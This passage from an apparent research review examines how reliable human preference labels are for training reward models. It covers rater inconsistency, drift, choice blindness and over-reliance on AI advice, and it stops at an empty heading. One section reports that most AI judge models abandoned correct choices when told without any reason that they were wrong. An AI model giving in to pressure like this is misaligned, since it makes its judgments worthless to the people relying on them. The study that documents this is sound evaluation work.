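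Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by checking whether a rater gives consistent answers at different times, to different wordings of the same item, to the same outputs in a different order, and across items that concern the same value. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean supportive would both pass these checks, so the checks can't detect that the two interpret the word differently.

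The evidence comes from two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses to their own prompts, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Both used scales of about 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

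Those rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, so in about half the person was scoring two different outputs. The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. After allowing for this, they counted 78 of the 673 cases (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent. Some of these are still hard to explain. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to much the same request in different technical terms.

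The closest thing to a re-rating is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would produce such scores, so they classed this case as a non-attitude, one of 25 in the set. They classed 14 cases as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a response that repeated the prompt, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

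The greeting shows that a score can be nearly meaningless. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They also matched the cases on prompt, response and model but not on the rest of the conversation, and differences there might explain some of the differences in scores. The PRISM ratings are scores for single responses, and a person with no idea what number a greeting deserves might still reliably prefer it to a rude reply.

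Their most striking figure concerns harm. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They measured inconsistency without any re-rating. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same annotator's scores were grouped at random

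A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores that were, on average, about 13 points higher than those of the other annotators. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, which judged a prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Panels of more consistent annotators reached the opposite verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels of less consistent annotators did so on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

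The ratio is a doubtful measure of whether people hold stable views. An annotator who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a serious privacy breach may be making a careful distinction, but will have a higher ratio than someone who gives both 90. The result shows that the choice of annotators can change a dataset's final labels, especially with small panels, but it is much weaker evidence that the excluded annotators had no real preferences.

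Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preference labels probably reflect stable preferences, particularly labels for clearly better and worse responses. They also acknowledge that their classifications required interpretation and that a single researcher characterised the PluriHarms prompt pairs. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model. They argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because these persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the prompts.

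### How often raters agree with themselves

To measure drift in preference labels, researchers need to show people the same pair of outputs twice, hiding their first choice the second time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale in a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one that used such information and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again.

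Participants favoured the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their own reward models only on the "much better" labels. Participants could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences, and people might agree with themselves less often on pairs that are harder to tell apart.

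Other tasks produce more stable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw three of the pairs again later in the same session with the order reversed. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, or the annotators may have remembered their answers, since as few as 12 items separated the two showings.

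Longer projects give raters time to learn. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, and then the first 30 again. On average, they kept 65% of their original technique labels. They also worked faster the second time, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale.

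Some of this drift may have been an improvement. Models given the later labels as examples identified techniques in other texts slightly better than models given the earlier labels. With 30 examples, the overlap between a model's answers and the annotators' labels was 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But the same annotators had produced the test labels after the first round and a session to clarify the task. The later examples may have matched the test better because both reflected the annotators' changed standards, whether or not those standards were more accurate. Agreement between annotators rose slightly among experts but not among non-experts.

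Drift can also be systematic. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each did in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, often starting the same sequence of labels one step earlier or later. One reader is too few to generalise from, but the case shows that the amount of drift can depend on which part of a judgment researchers measure.

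Few projects collect repeat labels from the same annotators. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) find that researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves, and argue that they should report this as well as agreement between annotators.

### Standards that shift as raters see more outputs

Raters also learn what they want by looking at outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people who were setting up automatic checks on a model's outputs while grading samples by hand. They needed criteria to grade the samples, but had to do some grading to work out what those criteria were. Five participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. The researchers called such changes "criteria drift".

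*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and lay users likewise added and refined criteria after seeing outputs. Some earlier concerns became less common, perhaps because the examples had narrowed participants' attention. The researchers asked whether participants had revised their standards or were only reacting to the outputs in front of them. A rater who has just read ten responses with invented references may usefully start checking references everywhere, or may start to overlook everything else.

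Seeing other outputs gives a rater later information, even when nobody argues with them. Someone who has labelled 200 pairs may judge the first pair again by a standard they did not have when they started. If the new standard is closer to what the label should measure, changing the label is a legitimate update.

### Separating contamination from legitimate updates

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about a third of labels no longer favored the same output after three days, though nobody had given the raters a new argument. If a third of labels also changed three days after raters read a model's critique, the critique would have had no visible effect. Measuring the effect of later information therefore requires subtracting the change that occurs without it, using comparable raters who re-rate similar pairs after the same delay and with the same other work in between.

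The next step is to ask what the remaining change follows. It may follow relevant evidence, or merely the fact that someone argued or disagreed. The pancake recipe offers a way to tell. Suppose four groups of 100 raters all choose response 1 at first and see the pair again a day later. These numbers are invented:

| What the raters see the next day | Now choose response 2 | After subtracting drift |
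|---|---|---|
| The pair alone | 20 | 0 |
| A note that another rater chose response 2 | 30 | 10 |
| The false justification about the eggs | 45 | 25 |
| The sound justification about the eggs | 60 | 40 |

Raters changed 60 labels after seeing the sound justification, but they would have changed 20 of those anyway, so the justification accounts for 40. The false justification accounts for 25 changes, although anyone who counted the eggs could have rejected it. Only the remaining 15 depend on what the recipe lists, so most of the effect in this example comes from the presence of an argument. If raters had changed only 22 labels after seeing the false justification, nearly all of the effect would have depended on what the recipe lists.

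Such a comparison cannot show which of the 60 raters changed their labels for a good reason. Some will have switched without counting anything, and would have switched just as readily if the justification had been false.

Raters can respond to mere disagreement without contaminating the label. If the label should be evidence about a fact, and the other rater is a careful cook, that rater's choice is some reason to look again and perhaps to switch. The label is contaminated when raters give that choice more weight than the other rater's reliability justifies. A false claim can also mislead a reasonable person who can't check it, so the test works best when raters can settle the matter from the outputs or a quick search.

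For judgments of taste, there may be no fact to check a label against. Researchers can still vary whether the later message is relevant to the label's purpose. If the user asked for a funny poem, "response 2 has better jokes" is relevant, unlike "response 2 took longer to generate". If a rater is equally likely to switch after either message, the rater is not responding to the poems.

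## When raters are shown an altered record of their own choice

A rater who returns to an item may see a record of their first choice. If the record is wrong, it contains no information about which output is better, so any change it causes in the label is contamination. Psychologists have studied false records of this kind since 2005, when Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Participants then explained some of their choices while looking at the photograph they had picked, but in three of the 15 rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

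Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) report in *‘This Is the Person You Selected’* that participants missed 308 of the 354 swaps (87%) at the time. Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018) describe in *(Choice) Blind Justice* how some justified the choice with details found only in the face they had rejected, such as a pair of earrings. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". It also occurs with opinions. In a later experiment, passers-by in a park rated their agreement with political and moral statements, and researchers used a trick clipboard to reverse some statements without changing the ratings. The passers-by missed more than half of the reversals.

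### Swapped responses in an annotation task

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to preference labels. Wu recruited 50 people online through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of short responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Participants read each conversation, saw both responses side by side and selected the better one. For ten of the pairs, a second page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. The page showed the response the participant had chosen for six of these pairs and the one they had rejected for the other four. The rejected response had no A or B label, and the participant could not see the one they had chosen.

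Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without objection (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The interval is probably a little too narrow because it treats the swaps as independent, although all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. The other 39 let all four swaps pass.

Wu also examined what the participants were defending. Language models compared each justification with both responses and sorted the 200 justifications into four groups:

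| Content of the justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | The participant wrote that this was not the answer they had selected |
| Reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for detail about Columbus's aims, which only the original response had |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the swapped response had |
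| Reasons too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant in the third group judged answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer's information as specific and accurate.

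### What the 91% measures

The 91% covers everyone who did not object in writing, and many of them may not have been fooled. Participants gave reasons that fitted their real choice in 69 (38%) of the 182 justifications without an objection, and clearly argued for the response they had rejected in only 42 (23%). Wu attributes the 69 to implicit memory, meaning the original choice still influenced people who had not consciously noticed the swap. But some participants may have thought of a reason while choosing and typed it without reading the new page.

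Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it and kept quiet, or worked it out only when asked. Evidence from pupil size is mixed. In later work, Johansson and colleagues found that people's pupils widened when they reported a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that people who say nothing usually haven't noticed. Wu cites a 2025 pupil study that suggests some people notice a swap without reporting it.

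Wu swapped the record shown to raters after they had chosen, but did not alter the stored label. The results show that raters will usually let a false record stand and will sometimes defend it. Wu argues that whether raters notice the swap does not matter for training, because a rater who notices and says nothing leaves the same corrupted label as one who never notices. That would be true if the platform had stored the wrong choice. The results do not show that ordinary datasets contain flipped labels, and Wu gives no estimate of how often a platform misreports a choice by accident. Wu's separate training runs used deliberately flipped labels to test what would happen to a reward model if such errors were common.

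Several features of the task probably made objections rare. Participants had to raise them unprompted, in a box meant for explaining their choice, and they could not compare the two responses again. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on screen. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Someone who hardly preferred one response has little reason to object when shown the other as their choice.

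The coding adds some uncertainty to the 91% figure and more to the breakdown of reasons. Objections are easy to identify, and two language models agreed perfectly on which justifications contained one. It is harder to tell which of two responses vague praise refers to. Wu checked the classifications by hand, and three more models then reviewed the justifications that seemed to fit the swapped response. Wu reclassified 13 of them as a result. The other groups had no second review.

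In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) made it much easier to object. Their 37 students chose between faces on a computer, then either picked the facial feature that best explained each choice or pressed a button for "I actually prefer the other face". They pressed the button for 63% of the swaps. Faces may be easier to tell apart than two paragraphs of text, so the button may not explain the whole difference between 9% and 63%. The difference is large enough that neither figure should be treated as a general rate of noticing.

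### Choosing again after a false record

Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pairs again, so the experiment cannot show whether a false record changes later preferences. The best evidence that it can comes from a study of choices between faces, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose one face from each of 15 pairs, swapped three of their choices, and then asked them to choose from all the pairs again. To test for the same effect in preference labels, researchers would need this sequence of a first choice, a false record and a second choice between the same options.

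Participants chose the same face again in 93.3% of the ordinary trials but only 56.6% of the swapped ones. When they had not noticed the swap, they chose the same face again only 43.8% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first rejected. They also rated the rejected faces higher at the end of the experiment, when they saw each face on its own.

People might come to like a face simply because they have looked at it for longer. Johansson and colleagues tested this by letting another group look at some of the rejected faces for ten seconds without claiming that they had chosen them. This group later kept 78% of those original choices, compared with 62% in a comparable group that had explained swapped choices. Extra viewing time may have had some effect, but the difference suggests that the false record also affected later choices.

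Johansson and colleagues think that people partly infer their preferences from what they believe they have chosen. But participants had also given reasons for the false choice, so the researchers could not separate the effect of believing they had made that choice from the effect of defending it. A platform that shows raters their earlier choice without asking them to justify it might therefore influence them less.

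The 93.3% baseline is also probably inflated, because participants in the ordinary trials became more likely to choose the same face again after holding the photo they had really chosen and explaining why they liked it. The gap between 93.3% and 56.6% therefore compares a true record with a false one. People who saw no record might fall somewhere in between.

A false record can also affect memory of the choice. Pärnamets and colleagues gave their students a memory test about 15 minutes after the choices. Students recognised the faces equally well whether or not a swap had occurred, so they had taken in the options. But when asked whether a face was the one they had originally chosen, they were right 78.1% of the time after ordinary trials and 61.8% after swaps. For swaps they had not reported, accuracy was 43.6%, slightly worse than guessing. These errors resemble source confusion in eyewitnesses.

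### Altered witness reports

Other researchers have altered people's reports of an event and then asked them about the event again. Cochran and colleagues call the resulting change in memory "memory blindness". Like other eyewitness research, these experiments are more directly relevant to a rater's memory than to the label.

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements about the film, including one that the older man wore glasses. While they were busy with another sheet or conversation, an experimenter used hidden stickers to change three of each participant's answers. A second experimenter read out the altered answers among others and asked participants to justify them. Participants corrected 61% of the 161 alterations and accepted the other 39%.

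Most participants who corrected an answer assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only three people said during the discussion that the answers were not their own. Many of these corrections might not have counted as detection under Wu's standard, which required an explicit statement that the response shown was not the one selected. Participants also accepted smaller alterations more readily than larger ones. If raters behave similarly, they may be more likely to miss a change from "slightly better" to "much better" than a reversed preference.

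Participants then answered a new questionnaire about the film. Where they had accepted an alteration, 68% of their new answers moved towards the false version, whereas only 19% of their unaltered answers changed at all. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because participants probably accepted alterations mainly where their memory was poor, and those answers would have been less stable anyway. Participants accepted 39% of the alterations, which suggests that about 27% of all altered answers (39% × 68%) moved towards the false version. Any answers that participants first corrected but that later moved would add to this figure.

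Some of those participants may also have been trying to look consistent, since they had defended the altered answers aloud immediately before the new questionnaire. Stille and colleagues reply that during the discussion nearly everyone had contradicted at least one answer attributed to them, but they accept that the experiment cannot establish a lasting change in memory.

*Memory blindness* (Cochran et al., 2016) reports two online experiments of this kind. In one, participants watched a slideshow of a man stealing a car stereo and picked a suspect from six photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different person's photograph as the one they had picked. When asked to choose again, 35% of these misled witnesses changed their pick, significantly more than in the control group. The figure was 54% among those who had missed the swap and 13% among those who had noticed it.

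*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes the other experiment, in which 165 students used 15-point scales to answer ten questions about details such as the thief's height. They later saw their answers again, with three answers shifted by four points. On the final test, the students had moved about one of the four points towards the altered answers, a weight on advice of roughly 0.25.

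Cochran told half of the students that the altered answers were another participant's. Those students shifted toward the altered answers at least as much as the students who thought the answers were their own, and one of the two measures showed a larger effect for them. A false record may therefore work much like any other misleading source, with no added effect from being presented as one's own. One possible reason is that people can compare a supposed record of their own answers with what they remember answering, but can't check a stranger's answers that way.

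### Why some false records have no effect

Sagana and colleagues got a very different result with photo lineups. In two experiments, 37 students watched films of minor crimes, identified the people in them, and then had to justify some identifications they had not made. When the students identified the culprits and victims again 24 hours later, only two changed an identification that the researchers had swapped, and neither chose the false one.

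These students could rely on strong memories. In one experiment, they had correctly identified 86% of the people whose lineups the researchers later swapped and retested, and in the other, 100%. About two-thirds noticed a swap immediately, and nearly all said in the final questionnaire that they had noticed one or suspected a manipulation, although the questionnaire may have prompted some of them. When the researchers waited 48 hours before showing other students a false identification, those students immediately noticed only 32% of the swaps.

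Having a clear reason for a choice may also help raters notice a swap. Sagana and colleagues asked another group which person in each film they found most sympathetic, and 74% noticed when the researchers swapped their choice. Many seemed to have chosen a victim or a bystander because of what happened in the film, so a different face did not fit their reason. Similarly, a rater who preferred a response because it gave the right number of eggs might notice a swap that a rater with a vague preference would miss.

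How researchers ask the second question also seems to matter. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 alterations. The researchers then told them that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals. Participants gave the false rating in only 2.7% of cases and recalled the exact original about as often as for unaltered ratings (46%). Their other answers drifted slightly towards the false ratings. Participants in the experiments on second choices of faces and on the kidnapping film received no such warning before answering again.

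Whether raters notice the false record explains part of the pattern, in line with the discrepancy detection principle, but its effect is hard to isolate because people who notice a swap probably had firmer memories or preferences to begin with and so would have changed their answers less anyway. The 24-hour delay doesn't fully explain the null result either. Cochran and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers raised people's ratings of their own psychological symptoms, such as excessive worrying. Those who missed the change still gave those symptoms higher ratings a week later.

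The results suggest that a false record influences people most when their original judgment was weak and nobody warns them that the record may be wrong. Among preference labels, close calls would therefore be most at risk. Raters are also most likely to change these labels without any prompting, so an experiment would have to account for those unprompted changes.

### AI judges told that they chose the other response

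Developers also use AI models to compare outputs, and Wu tested whether these judges would accept a false account of their choices. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of responses and gave reasons. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. In the calm condition, Wu replied as though the model had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. In the pressure condition, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The model's first answer stayed in its context, the text available to it when it replied.

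Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Pressure, in which someone disagreed without giving a reason, was far more effective, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu left out the other two because a coding error had combined pressure with a false account of the choice. Most models could therefore tell which response they had chosen, but gave it up under pressure.

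Wu then repeated the calm condition but had the models first give their choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still rejected the false account almost every time. Wu concludes that some models catch the error by comparing the claim with their earlier reasoning, while others go back to the original responses. But the choice was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 had the information it needed to reject the claim. It may have treated the message as a correction, which would be closer to giving in to pressure than to losing track of its choice.

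The human and AI results are not directly comparable, because the models had a true record of their first answer alongside the false claim, while Wu's human participants saw only the false record. A closer human test would leave the first choice on the screen while someone misdescribed it. The fifteen models also did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may respond differently.

Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more often when their first preference was weak, which would match the pattern in people. But Wu counted a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label in the dataset. A model can disagree with a human rater and still strongly prefer its own choice, so this result is only indirect evidence about weak preferences.

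## How a model's justification changes a rater's judgment

In Wu's pressure test, AI judges were told that the other response was better but not why. To help human raters with hard comparisons, a developer can also give them reasons, by showing them a model's critique of each output or its argument for one of them. This can correct a rater's mistake or lead the rater to make one. Researchers have tested this kind of help mostly on factual questions, with the critique or argument on the screen from the start.

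### What a justification contains

Suppose a model compares the two pancake recipes in the version where response 1 actually lists only two eggs. Its justification might include the line about eggs as evidence. The reasoning might be that doubling a two-egg recipe takes four eggs, so response 1 did not do what the user asked. The justification might also include a verdict that response 2 is better and a confidence figure, such as 90%.

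The evidence, verdict, reasoning and confidence figure in a model's justification can each affect a rater differently. Evidence can supply a fact the rater missed. A verdict gives the rater an answer to start from, and people tend to stay too close to a suggested answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Reasoning can save the rater effort, because following an argument is easier than constructing one, but a rater who finds the argument plausible may not check it. A confidence figure works mainly through the rater's trust in it, which is justified only if the model is right about as often as the figure implies.

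A rater who reads the quotation and counts the eggs will usually get the right answer, even if the model drew the wrong conclusion from the quotation. Raters can also favour the model's answer, right or wrong, because they anchor on it, trust the model or want to save effort. This is over-reliance when wrong advice makes them do worse than they would have done with no advice. Researchers need a comparison group of unaided raters to detect over-reliance, because a rater who accepts a wrong answer might have reached it alone.

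### Testing the parts separately

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed different parts of an AI fact-checker's output to different raters, who had to decide whether sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from responses that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

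The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while unaided raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided raters did better. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because a developer would most want a person to judge them.

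The main comparison used ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each. One group worked without help. The others saw search results, search results with the selected quotations, or combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One of these groups saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The material appeared above the sentence, with warnings that it could mislead.

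| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% |
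| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change |

The figure of about 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Evidence, reasoning and verdicts together helped raters most when the AI was right but hurt them badly when it was wrong, so the group did not do significantly better overall than unaided raters, who averaged 67.3%. Evidence without the AI's conclusions raised overall accuracy to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the displays.

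Showing raters the AI's confidence did little to protect them from its mistakes. Its confidence on these 280 sentences was never above 62%, and the display labelled it "low", but raters who saw a wrong verdict with this figure still did worse than unaided raters. They may have read 60% as a reason to agree. That is reasonable for a rater who has no view of their own, but it is a poor reason to abandon a careful judgment.

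It is less clear from the experiment which part of a justification causes the drop. Neither a verdict alone nor the displays with reasoning but no verdict caused a significant drop. However, the estimated drop for at least one of these was almost as large as for a verdict with confidence, so a bare verdict may not be safe. The benefit of evidence is also less certain than it appears in the table. Jain and colleagues compared each of nine displays against a no-help condition, and the result for evidence (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Evidence did significantly better than debate and verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays.

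The evidence may also have been good even when the AI's verdict was wrong. The table sorts sentences by that verdict, which raters in the evidence group never saw. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the AI may have found the right web page and misread it, so these raters would have received good evidence and no bad advice. The quotations were also verbatim and came from a model that had learned from human fact-checkers. A model trained to persuade raters might select quotations that mislead them.

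The debate avoided over-reliance, apparently because it had little effect at all. Raters who saw it averaged 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below the unaided group. Their display had twice as much text as the next longest, and many may have skipped it. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so the result is little evidence of how a better debate would work.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that was not significant. Explanations thus helped on average, but their effect on agreement did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so there is no good evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

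Practice changed the results of the fact-checking experiment. When Jain and colleagues ran a later wave with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%, and evidence no longer helped. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, averaged 70.0%, significantly worse than those with no help. The AI had not improved, so practised raters had less to learn from it and made more correct judgments that it could mislead them into changing. A developer who tests a display only on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started to lower accuracy.

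### Saved effort and trust in the source

Saving effort doesn't seem to fully explain why raters accept wrong advice. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, so raters without it could have tried harder. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did much worse on these sentences than unaided raters. They weren't rushing either, since raters took longer with every type of display than without help.

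*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. The drop was about as large when money depended on the answer. The rewards may have been too small, or raters may have tried hard and found the advice convincing. In the second case, more effort would help only if they spent it checking the advice.

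In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested effort and trust more directly, using suggestions without justifications. They asked 2,784 annotators to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Typically, an annotator read that a company's emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes "according to the AI" and had to say whether this was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors.

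Some annotators only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to enter the right figure. The second group rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but their accuracy did not suffer because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. An interface for collecting preference labels likewise favours agreement if raters can accept a model's justification with a click but must write a new one to disagree.

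About 1,200 of the annotators had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. This is a correlation, and the task favoured sceptical annotators because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Sceptical annotators also rejected more correct suggestions, so they might have been the less accurate group with an AI that was right 95% of the time.

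Annotators did not seem to form their trust in the AI during the task. Half of them saw three correct suggestions first and half saw three wrong ones, but this made no clear difference to how they handled the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference either. Some annotators would have misread the tables without any AI, and Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could count uncorrected errors but not measure over-reliance.

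### Why the studies disagree

The same kind of justification can raise accuracy in one study and lower it in another, partly because the models are right at different rates. The average effect is:

change in accuracy = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts together, they gained about 15 points where it was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong, for a net gain of about 2. If those effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the net gain would be about 12 points, compared with about 7 for evidence alone. Evidence alone would be better only if the AI were right less than about three-quarters of the time.

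The effects would change somewhat, since easier items leave raters less room to improve. But Jain and colleagues found that some of the more leading displays worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. However, a developer with such an accurate AI could just use its labels. Across all 1,918 sentences, raters with AI help did better than raters without it but never better than the AI alone.

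A legal task gave a more encouraging result, partly because the AI's advice was usually correct. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded and the lender's successor was asking the court to rule in its favour. Reviewers must check that the paperwork in these cases meets a list of legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases. Students working alone did half of the reviews, and students with an AI assistant did the other half. The assistant gave a verdict on each requirement, an explanation and quotations linked to the case files.

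Students with the assistant judged individual requirements correctly about 5 percentage points more often and worked 26% faster. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant gave them much the same combination of evidence, reasoning and verdicts that had misled the fact-checkers, but it was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Its evidence was also easier to check. A case file ran to about 55 pages, but a student could click on a quoted payment date and see it on the original page, whereas a fact-checker who doubted a web quotation might have had to start a new search.

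Worledge and colleagues found that assisted students still relied too much on the assistant in some cases. For several requirements, they accepted wrong recommendations where unaided students had reached the right answer. The numbers were small. Of 19 cases with a defect in the debtor's address, for instance, unaided students caught 68% and assisted students 63%, a difference of one case. Assisted students were much better at spotting requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, catching 94% of 18 such defects compared with 61% for unaided students. The assistant was useful on balance, but the study included too few defects to establish how often a wrong recommendation would mislead a reviewer.

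In the emissions task as well, annotators caught more errors when the errors were easier to check. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. A justification for a preference label may mix claims that anyone can check, such as that a recipe omits an ingredient, with claims that take expertise to check, such as that code will fail under heavy traffic.

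*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern on much harder questions. Its nine datasets included science questions, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people without help averaged 28.4%. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and averaged 38.3%.

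Most of that gain came from the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, not a significant change. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, noting that people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. But people did not over-rely in the sense of doing worse than with no advice, since their accuracy on these questions did not fall.

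Unaided people already got four-fifths of those questions wrong, so there was little room to do worse. Offering two answers may also have reduced the effect of a wrong one. People who adopted a suggestion when the model's main answer was wrong were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but they may have known more to begin with.

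The suggestions also seem to have done harm on some questions, which the average obscures. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong and most assisted people answered incorrectly, although most unaided people answered correctly. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because only a few people answered each question. Several of the 15 questions required tedious logic, which people could skip by accepting a suggestion. Others were about humour or the similarity of films, which are closer to the judgments of taste that preference labels often record.

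### When people answer before seeing the advice

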